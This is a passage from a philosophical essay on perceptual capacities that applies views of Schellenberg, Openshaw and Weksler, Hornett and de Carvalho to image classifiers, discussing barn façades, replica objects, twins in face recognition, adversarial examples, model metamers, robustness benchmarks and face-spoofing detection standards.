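In *Perceptual Capacities*, Schellenberg defends a view on which perceiving and hallucinating have more in common. She defines a perceptual capacity as one that functions to discriminate and single out particulars of a certain type. A particular can be an object, an event or an instance of a property, such as the red of one apple. Someone can employ such a capacity without succeeding. A person who hallucinates a white cup, for example, employs her capacity to single out white things, but there is nothing white for her to single out. Schellenberg calls this employing the capacity "baselessly".

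Schellenberg disagrees with Millar's view that one exercises an ability only by succeeding. She argues that someone who points and says "That's a horse" where there is no horse still uses the concept of a horse, but fails to refer to anything. She sees no reason to treat perceptual capacities differently.

The world sets the limits of a capacity, in her view, and the perceiver's opinion does not. If somebody takes a shape for a square when it isn't one, she has employed her capacity to single out squares and failed to single out a square. Applied to the country road, this means that Henry employs a capacity to single out barns when he looks at a façade, and that it fails, while his capacities to single out white surfaces and rectangular doors succeed. (Schellenberg describes perceptual capacities as low-level, but Openshaw and Weksler, in *Perceptual capacitism*, point out that she elsewhere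 includes a capacity to single out a dog as opposed to a robot dog.)

According to Schellenberg, the existence and identity of a perceptual capacity depend on a type of thing, not on any particular object. A person can have a capacity without ever having met anything of the relevant type, since it could be innate, and can use it when nothing of that type is present. But the capacity couldn't exist if nothing of that type had ever existed, so there could be no perceptual capacity to single out unicorns. The same capacity can single out Judy today and Trudy tomorrow. The particular object matters only when we describe what the capacity achieves on a given occasion.

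Schellenberg's notion of discrimination is also less demanding than Goldman's. To single out a barn, Henry must register some difference between it and its actual surroundings, such as the field and the sky. He doesn't have to be able to tell it from a façade that might have stood there instead. She attributes the ability to rule out absent alternatives to cognition, not perception.

It is less clear what makes Henry's capacity one for barns. He singles out barn *fronts* every time, whether or not there is a barn behind them, so we could also say that he has a capacity for barn fronts that never fails. Schellenberg can't reply that he learned it by looking at real barns, because she holds that a capacity's function doesn't depend on its history. She discusses Swampman, an imaginary creature that lightning creates by chance as an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson, and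 says it would have all of Davidson's capacities. So she needs some other reason to count Henry's response to a façade as a failure. The problem is worse for a classifier, because the most obvious reason for calling it a barn classifier is that its designers trained it on pictures of barns.

### Two matchboxes and Molyneux's question

Openshaw and Weksler criticise Schellenberg's theory with a case they adapt from Elizabeth Anscombe. Elizabeth looks into a stereoscope, which uses mirrors to show each eye a different matchbox. The matchboxes are red and exactly alike, and she seems to see only one. Openshaw and Weksler think it is clear that she sees both. Elijah looks at a single matchbox with both eyes, without a stereoscope, and his internal state is the same as Elizabeth's. Schellenberg's account implies that Elizabeth and Elijah employ the same capacities.

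It is hard to see how the same capacity could single out two matchboxes for Elizabeth and one for Elijah. If the capacity is neutral about number, Elijah's experience should be too, but he can know just by looking that he is seeing one matchbox. If Elizabeth uses the capacity twice, so does Elijah, since they are alike inside. One could say that everybody uses it once for each eye. Openshaw and Weksler reply that people with both eyes open don't have two visual experiences side by side. A pencil close to the face and pointing away from it appears at a slightly different angle to each eye, and at an angle in between when both are open. So what one eye picks out may never appear in the experience.

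They conclude that which capacity a person employs depends partly on the environment. Elizabeth and Elijah have all the same capacities in everyday life, but he employs one for seeing a single matchbox and she employs an unusual one for seeing two. They compare this with a golfer's ability to strike a ball, which they say isn't an ability to move her body in a certain way whether or not a ball is there. They apply the same idea to Henry and, like Millar, hold that he keeps his capacity to tell by looking that something is a barn but can't employ it among the façades.

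The matchbox example is stronger than the golf example. A coach who watches a practice swing learns something about how the golfer will strike a real ball, so it seems useful to recognise a skill that is the same with or without a ball. It is even more useful with a classifier, because an engineer can copy the weights to another machine and expect the copy to behave the same way.

Hornett (2021), in *Perceptual capacities, discrimination, and the senses*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Schellenberg pays too little attention to what is inside the perceiver. Schellenberg distinguishes capacities only by what they single out, so singling out a cube by sight and singling it out by touch are two uses of the same capacity. It follows that people who go blind don't lose any capacity to perceive shapes. Hornett finds this implausible, because one reason for talking about capacities is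 to explain what a blind person has lost.

Hornett also raises William Molyneux's old question of whether someone born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch could tell them apart by sight as soon as she was able to see. Researchers investigate this by testing people who gained their sight late. Hornett argues that on Schellenberg's account the answer has to be yes, because the patient already has the capacity to single out cubes, her eyes now work, and there is a cube in front of her in good light, so she only has to pay attention. A philosophical theory of capacities shouldn't be able to settle an experimental question in advance.

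Hornett also asks what the general capacity to perceive is supposed to let a perceiver discriminate. With a capacity for red, a perceiver can tell red things from other visible things. The capacity to perceive would have to let the perceiver tell perceptible objects from something else, but anything else the perceiver could detect would be perceptible too.

Hornett himself thinks people have a few broad capacities, closely tied to the senses, which can be better or worse in many respects. This seems the more practical way to describe a machine with several sensors. If its camera breaks, it loses one ability to detect barns, even if its depth sensor can still find them. Hornett also thinks that when we explain a success or failure by a capacity, we attribute it to the perceiver's make-up rather than to the circumstances. A woman who never sees red because she lives in a black and white room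 may still have the capacity to see it. He would describe the same failure quite differently from Openshaw and Weksler.

### Perception as exploration

These cases all involve someone looking at an object from one place. In *An ecological approach to disjunctivism*, de Carvalho (2019) treats perceiving as something that people and animals do by moving around. He builds on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that perceivers pick up information already in their surroundings. For instance, an object standing on the ground hides the same amount of the ground's texture whether it is near or far, and someone walking towards it can use this constant relation to perceive its size. This information isn't available when no ground is in view. Similarly, a shark can find flatfish by their electric fields because, where sharks live, fields of that type come from edible things.

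On this account, a perceptual skill is a way of adjusting to something in the environment, so nobody can exercise it where that thing is absent. Suppose a researcher buries an electrode that produces the same field as a flatfish, and a shark bites it. By de Carvalho's standard, the shark has tried and failed to exercise its skill, because exercising it means succeeding. He answers the worry that this wins the argument by definition with a comparison to free fall. If an object falls in some other way, physicists conclude that it wasn't falling freely, not that their definition is false. He thinks we should judge his definition of a skill by how well the whole theory works.

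The theory explains well why façades fool passing drivers. De Carvalho discusses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. He says that each line provides part of the information that the ridge of a real roof would, but the viewer can't get the rest by moving around, because it is only a drawing. A façade seen from the road also provides only part of the information that a barn would, but a driver can get the rest by walking round it. Exploration helps less in telling an individual object from a replica. If the copy of Maria's car is good enough, she could walk round it and open every door without finding a difference.

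### Two cameras with the same input

The clearest test of these views is a pair of systems that differ only in the object in front of them. Suppose an engineer copies the weights and stored pictures from Maria's garage camera to a camera in a workshop. Her car is in the garage and its replica is in the workshop, in the same position and the same light, so both cameras produce exactly the same numbers. Both systems then perform the same calculation and output "Maria's car", which is true in the garage and false in the workshop. If somebody swaps the cars overnight, the outputs will stay the same, but only the workshop's will be true.

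| View | Do both systems use the same ability? | How the two cases differ |
|---|---|---|
| Purely internal | Yes | Only in which car is there |
| Schellenberg | Yes | The ability singles out a different car in each place |
| McDowell | Yes, but it succeeds only in the garage | The fact that the car is Maria's is apparent only in the garage |
| Openshaw and Weksler | No | The workshop doesn't allow the ability to recognise Maria's car to operate |
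| de Carvalho | No | The workshop system only attempts to use it |

The table shows how these philosophers' views would most naturally extend to garage cameras, which none of them was writing about. It assumes that a system's state can stand in for a person's experience. De Carvalho might well say that a fixed camera doesn't perceive anything, since it can't explore.

Schellenberg's row leaves out a complication. If the ability is to single out *cars*, it also succeeds in the workshop, because there is a car there. The mistake is then in the label, which connects that car with Maria.

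The label's meaning depends on the car used to make the stored picture as well as the car in view. Both systems compare the view with a stored picture of Maria's car, and we can treat the output as the claim that the car in view is the car in that picture. If the engineer had instead made the picture from the copy, under the same conditions and with the same resulting numbers, the label would mean that the car in view is the copy.

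| Car in the stored picture | Maria's car in view | The copy in view |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's car | True | False |
| The copy | False | True |

The weights, the stored numbers, the input and the output are the same in all four cases. This is the best argument that the particular object determines which ability a system has. If one system can recognise Maria's car and another can recognise the copy, nothing inside them accounts for the difference. Someone who thinks abilities are internal could reply that both systems have the same ability, matching a view with a stored picture, and that the table only records which cars this ability happens to connect. It is hard to see what test could decide between these descriptions, since they predict the same outputs and errors.

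On any of these views, Maria can't find out which system is right by inspecting the weights or the scores. She would need other evidence, such as a chassis number. The garage camera has made no mistake, but the workshop's mistake shows that the camera would have given the same answer with the copy in front of it, so it can't tell the two cars apart from pictures like these. Whether it still recognises Maria's car depends on how easily the copy could have been in the garage, as in the case of Henry and the barn.

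### Twins and face recognition

Perfect copies of cars are rare, but identical twins are common enough to appear in the photographs that face recognition systems compare. In face verification, a system scores the similarity of two photographs and accepts them as showing the same person if the score reaches a threshold. The false acceptance rate for this task, called the false match rate, is the share of pairs showing different people that the system accepts.

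Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, but it also makes the system reject more genuine pairs. Slides by Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, illustrate this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recent algorithms scored the pair so high that a threshold set at either score would accept fewer than one in two million pairs of different people. An algorithm from 2014 scored it so low that any threshold accepting it would also have accepted about 48% of pairs of different people.

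A system can have a low false match rate for the general population and still be unable to distinguish identical twins. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, including 40 pairs of identical twins, and a system accepts every pair of twins as one person but never confuses anybody else. The residents form 49,995,000 possible pairs, of which the system wrongly accepts 40. Its false match rate is about one in 1.25 million, so it would meet a requirement of fewer than one false match in a million despite being wrong about every pair of twins.

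To measure the error rate for twins, a tester has to compare photographs of one twin with photographs of the other. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) covers verification accuracy on distinguishing twins separately from NIST's other tests. Grother's more recent slides also list telling twins apart among NIST's face benchmarks, alongside comparing two faces and searching for one face among many.

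A stricter threshold would keep Trudy out of Judy's phone and still let Judy in only if Judy's photographs scored higher than her sister's. Suppose Judy's photographs score between 0.80 and 0.95 against the stored one, depending on the light and her age, and Trudy's score between 0.78 and 0.93. A threshold of 0.94 would exclude Trudy, but it would also lock Judy out most of the time. Part of the difficulty may be the tolerance that lets a system accept a man after five years, because a face can change more in that time than twins differ from each other on one afternoon.

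Photographs of the twins, unlike those of the two cars, aren't identical, so a better encoder might tell the twins apart. The cases are otherwise alike. A tester can't tell from the score alone which sister was photographed, so counting false matches requires a record of who was in each photograph.

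## Adversarial examples compared with replicas

The system gives the same answer when the copy replaces Maria's car, or Trudy replaces Judy, even though the object is different. An adversarial example makes a system change its answer about the same object, because somebody has altered the picture in a way that people would ignore. A classifier can have either fault without the other, and training that reduces one can make the other worse.

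### When the answer changes and the object doesn't

Let x be a picture, f(x) the label that a classifier correctly gives it, and δ a list of changes to the numbers in the picture. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and researchers choose a limit ε that they hope is small enough to keep the true class the same. In many studies, the size is the largest change to any single colour value in the picture (the ℓ∞ norm). A limit of 4/255 then means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 4.

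A classifier is robust at x if its label for x stays the same under every change within the limit. Its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly, both unchanged and under every such change. Nobody can try every change, so published figures usually give the accuracy under a particular attack, which a better attack could lower.

A tiny alteration can change the label because a picture contains so many numbers. The roadside classifier described earlier gave a barn a score of 6 for "barn" and 3 for "silo", a lead of 3. Suppose it takes colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that moving any one of these by a full unit would shift the lead by 0.0015. Changing one number by 4/255 then shifts the lead by only about 0.00002. But if all 150,528 numbers change by that amount in the directions that favour "silo",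 the lead shifts by about 3.5 and the label becomes "silo". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the lead by about 0.01, so ordinary camera noise rarely changes the label.

Real networks don't add up their inputs this simply. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that researchers first blamed the networks' nonlinear steps for adversarial examples. They later found that networks can treat pictures far from their training examples too linearly, so that small differences accumulate from layer to layer.

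In *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, Turnbull and Čevora (2023) argue more generally that some pictures must lie very close to the boundaries between labels, because pictures can vary almost continuously but a classifier has only a few labels. This is as true of people as of machines, and they illustrate it with photographs of dogs that are hard to tell from muffins. The argument shows that such pictures exist, but it doesn't explain why a clear photograph of a barn should be one of them.

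### When the object changes and the answer doesn't

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the reverse failure in the same terms. Let O(x) be the true class of what the picture shows. The classifier again starts with a correct label, and the failure occurs when

$$\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon, \qquad O(x+\delta) \neq O(x), \qquad f(x+\delta) = f(x)$$

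The altered picture must still show something that people can classify. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but some classifiers still classify it as a 3. These classifiers are excessively invariant, meaning they ignore differences that matter to the task.

Barn façades fit this definition only in part. Tramèr and colleagues get the true class by asking people to label the picture. If a barn and a façade give identical pictures, neither people nor any algorithm can label them differently, by the limit described earlier. The true class then depends on something outside the picture, so no function O of the picture could give it. But if a façade leaves a visible trace, such as sky showing through an upper window, a classifier that ignores the trace is excessively invariant, and a better one could use it.

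Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave an early demonstration with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They built a network in which every step is reversible, so that it loses no information about the picture. Its output is a list of numbers that includes a score for each class, and only these scores determine the label. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked mostly like the second photograph, yet the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

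Their network made about as many errors on ordinary photographs as other networks of the time, and a standard network showed the same fault when they attacked it by another method. Because the reversible network lost no information, it still contained what would have exposed the switch. Similarly, in Sam's eyebrow problem, his percepts register a difference between the twins that does not affect his belief. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the training objective, which rewards correct labels and does not require a network to use every relevant feature once a few are enough.

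### Why reducing one fault can increase the other

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. Designers repeatedly alter the training pictures to cause errors and teach the network to give the original labels anyway. Those labels remain correct only if no alteration within the limit changes a picture's true class.

Whether that holds depends on how one measures the size of a change. Suppose the measure is ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the values again run from 0 to 1. Brightening a whole picture of a barn by 0.1 gives a change of size 39. Replacing a dark window of 20 × 20 pixels with sky, by changing 1,200 numbers by 0.6 each, gives a change of size 21. A classifier that keeps its label under every change up to size 39 will keep it when the picture is brightened, but also when the window is replaced. A limit of 20 would allow the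 label to change when the window is replaced, but would not guarantee that it stays the same when the picture is brightened.

Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of size 19, no larger than some random noise that people can't see. They also prove that finding a measure of change without this defect is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, anyone could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

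The test of this effect used MNIST, an old dataset of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test digits, one classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people labelled the results. The classifier agreed with them on 12% of the edited digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier's label would stay the same even when the changes turned one digit into another.

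All the robust classifiers tested did worse on such digits than an undefended one. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported this pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Training the classifiers to ignore small shifts and rotations made them agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

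A limit of 0.4 is very large, and these digits are much simpler than photographs. Current ImageNet tests commonly use 4/255, or about 0.016, which is too small to turn a dark window into sky. The trade-off may therefore be weak at today's limits, but it may not disappear. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit classifiers trained with limits below 0.1 were easier to fool in this way than the undefended one.

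### Model metamers

Both definitions start from small changes to a picture. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) removed that restriction to find out what else networks ignore. They adjusted random noise until a network's response at a chosen stage nearly matched its response to a natural picture. The result, called a model metamer, gives later stages nearly the same information as the natural picture, so the network gives both the same label.

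Feather and colleagues then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignored only what people ignore, its metamers would still look like the original object. People did worse with metamers from later stages of all ten standard networks in the main tests, and were close to guessing with those from the last stage. Many of these pictures look like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to recognise spoken words.

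Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the metamers of the more robust ones were not reliably easier to recognise (the correlation was 0.31, not statistically significant). So the training brings a network somewhat closer to human vision, but the network's robustness score is a poor measure of how close.

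A metamer of a barn is not a replica, because nobody would mistake it for a barn. It also isn't an invariance-based example in Tramèr's sense, since that definition excludes pictures people can't classify. A camera on a country road won't record one by chance, so a network could respond to some noise patterns as it does to barns and still classify everything on the road correctly. But metamers do show that a network can label objects correctly while ignoring differences that people notice.

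### Which failure counts more against recognition

| What the classifier meets | True class | What people see | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversarial example | Unchanged | The same object | Changes |
| A perfect façade | Changes | No difference | Stays the same |
| A façade with a visible flaw | Changes | A difference, if they look closely | Stays the same |
| A late-stage metamer | No recognisable object | Often noise | Stays the same |

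Under Harding and Sharadin's test, a model's output should change only when an alteration matters to the task. This covers both kinds of failure, since a classifier fails on façades when it doesn't change its answer and on adversarial examples when it does. But the test counts only alterations the model could encounter. On a road where nobody is trying to fool the camera, façades may count, but adversarial changes don't. Both may count if a barn's owner stands to gain from a wrong label.

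A perfect barn façade seems to be the weakest evidence that the classifier can't recognise barns, since it would fool a driver too. An adversarial example wouldn't fool the driver, who could still see the barn. The alteration affects only the classifier, unlike fog, which hides the barn from everybody. This is a reason to doubt that the alteration merely masks the classifier's ability, as fog does, even though the correct label returns once the alteration is removed.

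A classifier that misses some altered barns can still be right every time it applies the label "barn", whereas accepting things that aren't barns, such as replicas, makes the label less informative. An attacker can also cause the second error by altering a picture of a silo until the classifier calls it a barn.

Mistaking a façade with a visible flaw for a barn probably counts most against recognition. The picture contains the information needed to tell the façade from a barn, a careful person would use it, and the mistake doesn't require anyone to tamper with the picture. The classifier directly fails the condition in line 1 of the argument, that a system recognises barns only if it can tell them from other things. Adversarial examples matter more for what they suggest about the classifier's correct answers. If a faint pattern can change the answer from "barn" to "silo", perhaps faint patterns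 also helped to produce the original answer.

### Features that people don't use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave evidence for this suspicion in 2019. They argued that adversarial examples exploit real regularities, which people don't notice but which help to predict the class of new photographs. The common view had been that adversarial examples exploit accidental quirks that networks pick up from their training pictures.

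Buckner describes two of their results. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new photographs well, even though the training labels looked wrong to people because they matched the alterations and not the visible objects. Networks trained on pictures without the fragile patterns were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. If different networks learn the same useful regularities, that would also explain why an alteration made to fool one network often fools another.

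Buckner accepts that the patterns are useful but argues that this doesn't show they belong to the objects. He argues that besides signal and noise there are artefacts, which are introduced by the process of observation but can still help with prediction. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the sun was, but there was no flare in the sky. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where he used to cycle, and where the flickering light gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

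He also warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real markings on plumage that looks plain to people. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. A film director, for example, may want lens flares.

Buckner suggests three ways to make progress. Researchers could classify the patterns and trace which design choices produce them. They could check whether very different networks find the same pattern in the same data, which would make it less likely that the pattern comes from one method. They could also intervene, much as a pill might have stopped Buckner's aura without changing the trees.

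All three could be applied to a barn classifier. Suppose it relies on a faint halo that one camera's software adds along straight rooflines. In ordinary farmland, the halo might predict barns very well, but a façade with a straight roofline would have it too, and a barn photographed with a different camera would not. Now suppose the classifier relies on a fine grain that timber has and papier-mâché lacks. People can't see the grain from the road, so they would count it as alien, although it would make the classifier better than they are at telling barns from façades. Training the classifier to ignore every pattern people can't see would make it ignore the grain as well.

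Some critics would go further and say that a classifier with adversarial examples was never recognising objects at all. They think it responds to patterns in pictures that usually accompany barns, and that adversarial examples show what happens when one occurs without the other. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy came close to saying this in 2015, in a passage that Buckner quotes. They worried that such networks build "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data", which would make the classifier itself a sort of façade.

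Turnbull and Čevora stress that an image of a thing is not the thing, which is a premise for this view. Wings and ears, for example, can look alike in photographs though they are very different in life. But Turnbull and Čevora use the premise to explain why errors are inevitable. It can't show that no recognition takes place, because people also recognise barns in photographs.

An error on an altered picture doesn't prove that a network lacks the capacity to recognise barns, just as one failure among façades doesn't. The critics need to show that the network's correct answers on ordinary pictures rest on patterns with no real connection to barns. The second result from Ilyas and colleagues gives them some support, since accuracy fell when the fragile patterns were removed. But a network that still classifies most photographs correctly without those patterns must be using something else.

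### Do adversarial images affect people?

Adversarial images would be poor evidence of whether networks recognise objects if people responded to them as networks do. The early evidence concerned "fooling images", which look like abstract patterns or noise but are confidently assigned to a class by a network. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often guess which label a machine had chosen. In several of their experiments, close to 90% of participants did better than chance. According to Buckner, Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks do model how similar things look to people, but lack the means to distinguish what something looks like from what it is. If so, fooling images exploit the same weakness as façades.

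Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed these experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (eLife) and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine. In one experiment, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, and anyone who matched the machine on two images counted as doing better than chance. By that method, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine. The real participants matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with the 2% expected from guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment matched it on as many as half.

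Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, in which people chose among four labels for each image, including the network's. One image contains a bright orange curve, and the network was more than 99% confident that it showed a volcano. When the other three labels were random, people picked the network's label for 49.8% of such images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the other labels also suited the image (a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, in the case of the volcano), agreement fell to 28.5%. The participants apparently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, without recognising the object the network had named.

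The results were different for altered photographs. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, a team mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. Both might clearly show an omelette, but one alteration pushed networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In one block of trials they asked each participant which picture was more cat-like, and in the next, which was more truck-like.

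People's answers depended on the question, so they weren't simply choosing the clearer or more distorted picture. When no colour value changed by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale, people chose the picture that the alteration predicted on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the alterations did so on 85.3%. The effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, add that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

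These findings are compatible with those of Dujmović and colleagues, who used images with no visible object for people to compare. People seem to register a little of what misleads networks, but it hardly affects what they take the object to be. Even with changes of up to 16 on the same scale, participants made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what a picture showed. The classifier's error therefore can't be excused, as it could be with a perfect façade, on the grounds that a person in its place would have made the same mistake.

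### How robust current systems are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is the usual reference for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, as a combination of four attack methods. For ImageNet, the attacks can change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the following results for four strong, adversarially trained classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

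| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |

About 78% of Swin-L's correct answers stay correct under the attack, so at least those answers don't depend on patterns that AutoAttack can disrupt within this limit. Reznik and colleagues consulted the leaderboard in February 2025, and newer classifiers may do better.

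A classifier's robustness score under one measure of a change's size doesn't carry over to other measures. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten leading classifiers of small CIFAR-10 pictures, which RobustBench tests with AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255. The paper reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points, which presumably means accuracy is that much lower when the attacker can also choose how the change's size is measured.

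Vision-language models are much weaker without special training. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), the original LLaVA fails almost completely under attacks with a limit of 8/255.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested versions of LLaVA with perturbations of up to 4/255 and 8/255, using an automated attack called APGD and a stronger combination of attacks. They replaced CLIP's encoder with one adversarially trained on a very large set of pictures and captions. Compared with earlier defences, which keep the encoder close to the original CLIP, this raised accuracy on questions by an average of 11.7% under strong attacks. It also raised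 CIDEr, which scores how well captions match human-written ones, by 28 points. Adversarial training of the whole model made results worse if the encoder was fragile to begin with, which suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from the encoder.

Malik and colleagues also found that applying strong random transformations to the picture just before it enters the model raised an undefended LLaVA's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models. In that test, the attacker knew the model but not the transformations.

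*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports large gains. Attacks cut plain CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 59.69% to 1.15%, while the best defence kept it at 58.42%. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack and the perturbation limit, so this figure is useful for comparing the defences in that paper but not for comparing CLIP with Swin-L.

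### Robust classifiers and human categories

A classifier that resists small alterations could still separate classes differently from how people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this by using an image generator to find pictures that pairs of their four robust classifiers labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. They made 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people chose between the two labels for some of them.

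Each classifier's answers matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average has to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always disagree about such a picture and people have only two labels to choose from, so exactly one classifier matches each choice. But none of the four classifiers matched people clearly better than the others. The pictures weren't too ambiguous for people to agree on, since a person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

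A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were meant to be divisive, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure how often these classifiers would disagree with people about ordinary photographs. But people mostly agreed on what the pictures showed, and the classifiers agreed with them noticeably less, despite years of work on making classifiers robust.

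## Spoofed faces, painted roads and decoys

A thief can try to unlock another person's phone by holding up a photograph of the owner, which is simpler than making an adversarial example. Face recognition companies have dealt with such replicas for years, and independent laboratories now measure how often their systems accept a fake and how often they reject a real person. Replicas have also appeared in front of cars, but the evidence there is much more limited.

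### Whose face it is, and whether anyone is there

A bank that opens accounts online may ask a new customer for a selfie and a picture of an identity document. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes three subsystems that usually handle these pictures. One checks whether the document is real. Another, the matcher, compares the face in the selfie with the face on the document. The third, called presentation attack detection, looks for signs that the camera is facing a print, a screen or a mask instead of a live face.

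Suppose Judy's phone uses a matcher and an attack detector, and both work well.

| In front of the camera | Does the face match Judy's? | Is it a live face? | Should the phone unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A photograph of Judy | Yes | No | No |
| A stranger | No | Yes | No |
| Judy's twin, Trudy | Often | Yes | No |

The matcher is right about the photograph, because the face in it is Judy's, just as a friend who looks at it and says "that's Judy" is right. The phone makes an error only if it treats the match as showing that Judy is present. A better matcher wouldn't fix this and might make it slightly worse, since it would recognise her even in a poor print. An attack detector can't help with Judy's sister Trudy, because she is a live person too.

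Whether a system has failed to recognise Judy therefore depends on which job it was meant to do, just as it matters whether the barn classifier was meant to detect barns or only barn fronts. The classifier's designers could likewise add a separate façade detector and leave the classifier unchanged.

### How the standard counts errors

The international standard for testing attack detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3. The current edition covers testing methods, the reporting of results and the classification of known attacks, but not the security of the whole system (ISO, 2023). It also covers only attacks at the capture device (IEC, 2023), so it excludes attacks that bypass the camera and feed a recording straight into the software.

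The standard uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of spoofs that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. Testers group spoofs by type, such as printed photographs or silicone masks, and report the APCER for each type.

Grouping attacks by type matters because an average can hide a complete failure on one type. Suppose a test uses 900 printed photographs and 100 masks, and the detector stops every photograph but accepts every mask. Its overall false acceptance rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows this will use a mask. Some researchers therefore report only the result for the worst type, as *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) does. Even a single type can be hard to test properly, because 200 pictures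 of one mask are little evidence of how the detector will handle another. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) mentions the variety of attack instruments and the differences between individual examples as statistical problems.

A spoof also has to get past the matcher. If the detector accepts 10% of masks and the matcher accepts 60% of those, 6% of attempts succeed. The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure for complete systems called RIAPAR. ID R&D, a company that sells attack detectors, describes it as essentially the sum of the false accepts and the false rejects. Total variation distance limits the same kind of sum. The standard sets no pass mark. According to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, the "levels" in advertisements come from a testing programme run by the laboratory iBeta.

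### What NIST found

In 2023, NIST tested 82 attack-detection algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). The algorithms were "passive", meaning that they analysed an existing picture or video and couldn't prompt anyone to blink or turn their head. They also had no depth or infrared sensor.

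The table shows results for still pictures in which the attacker tries to pass as somebody else. Each algorithm's threshold is set to reject 1% of genuine pictures.

| Type of attack | Attack pictures | Accepted by the best algorithm | Accepted by the tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or tablet screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
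| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 59% |

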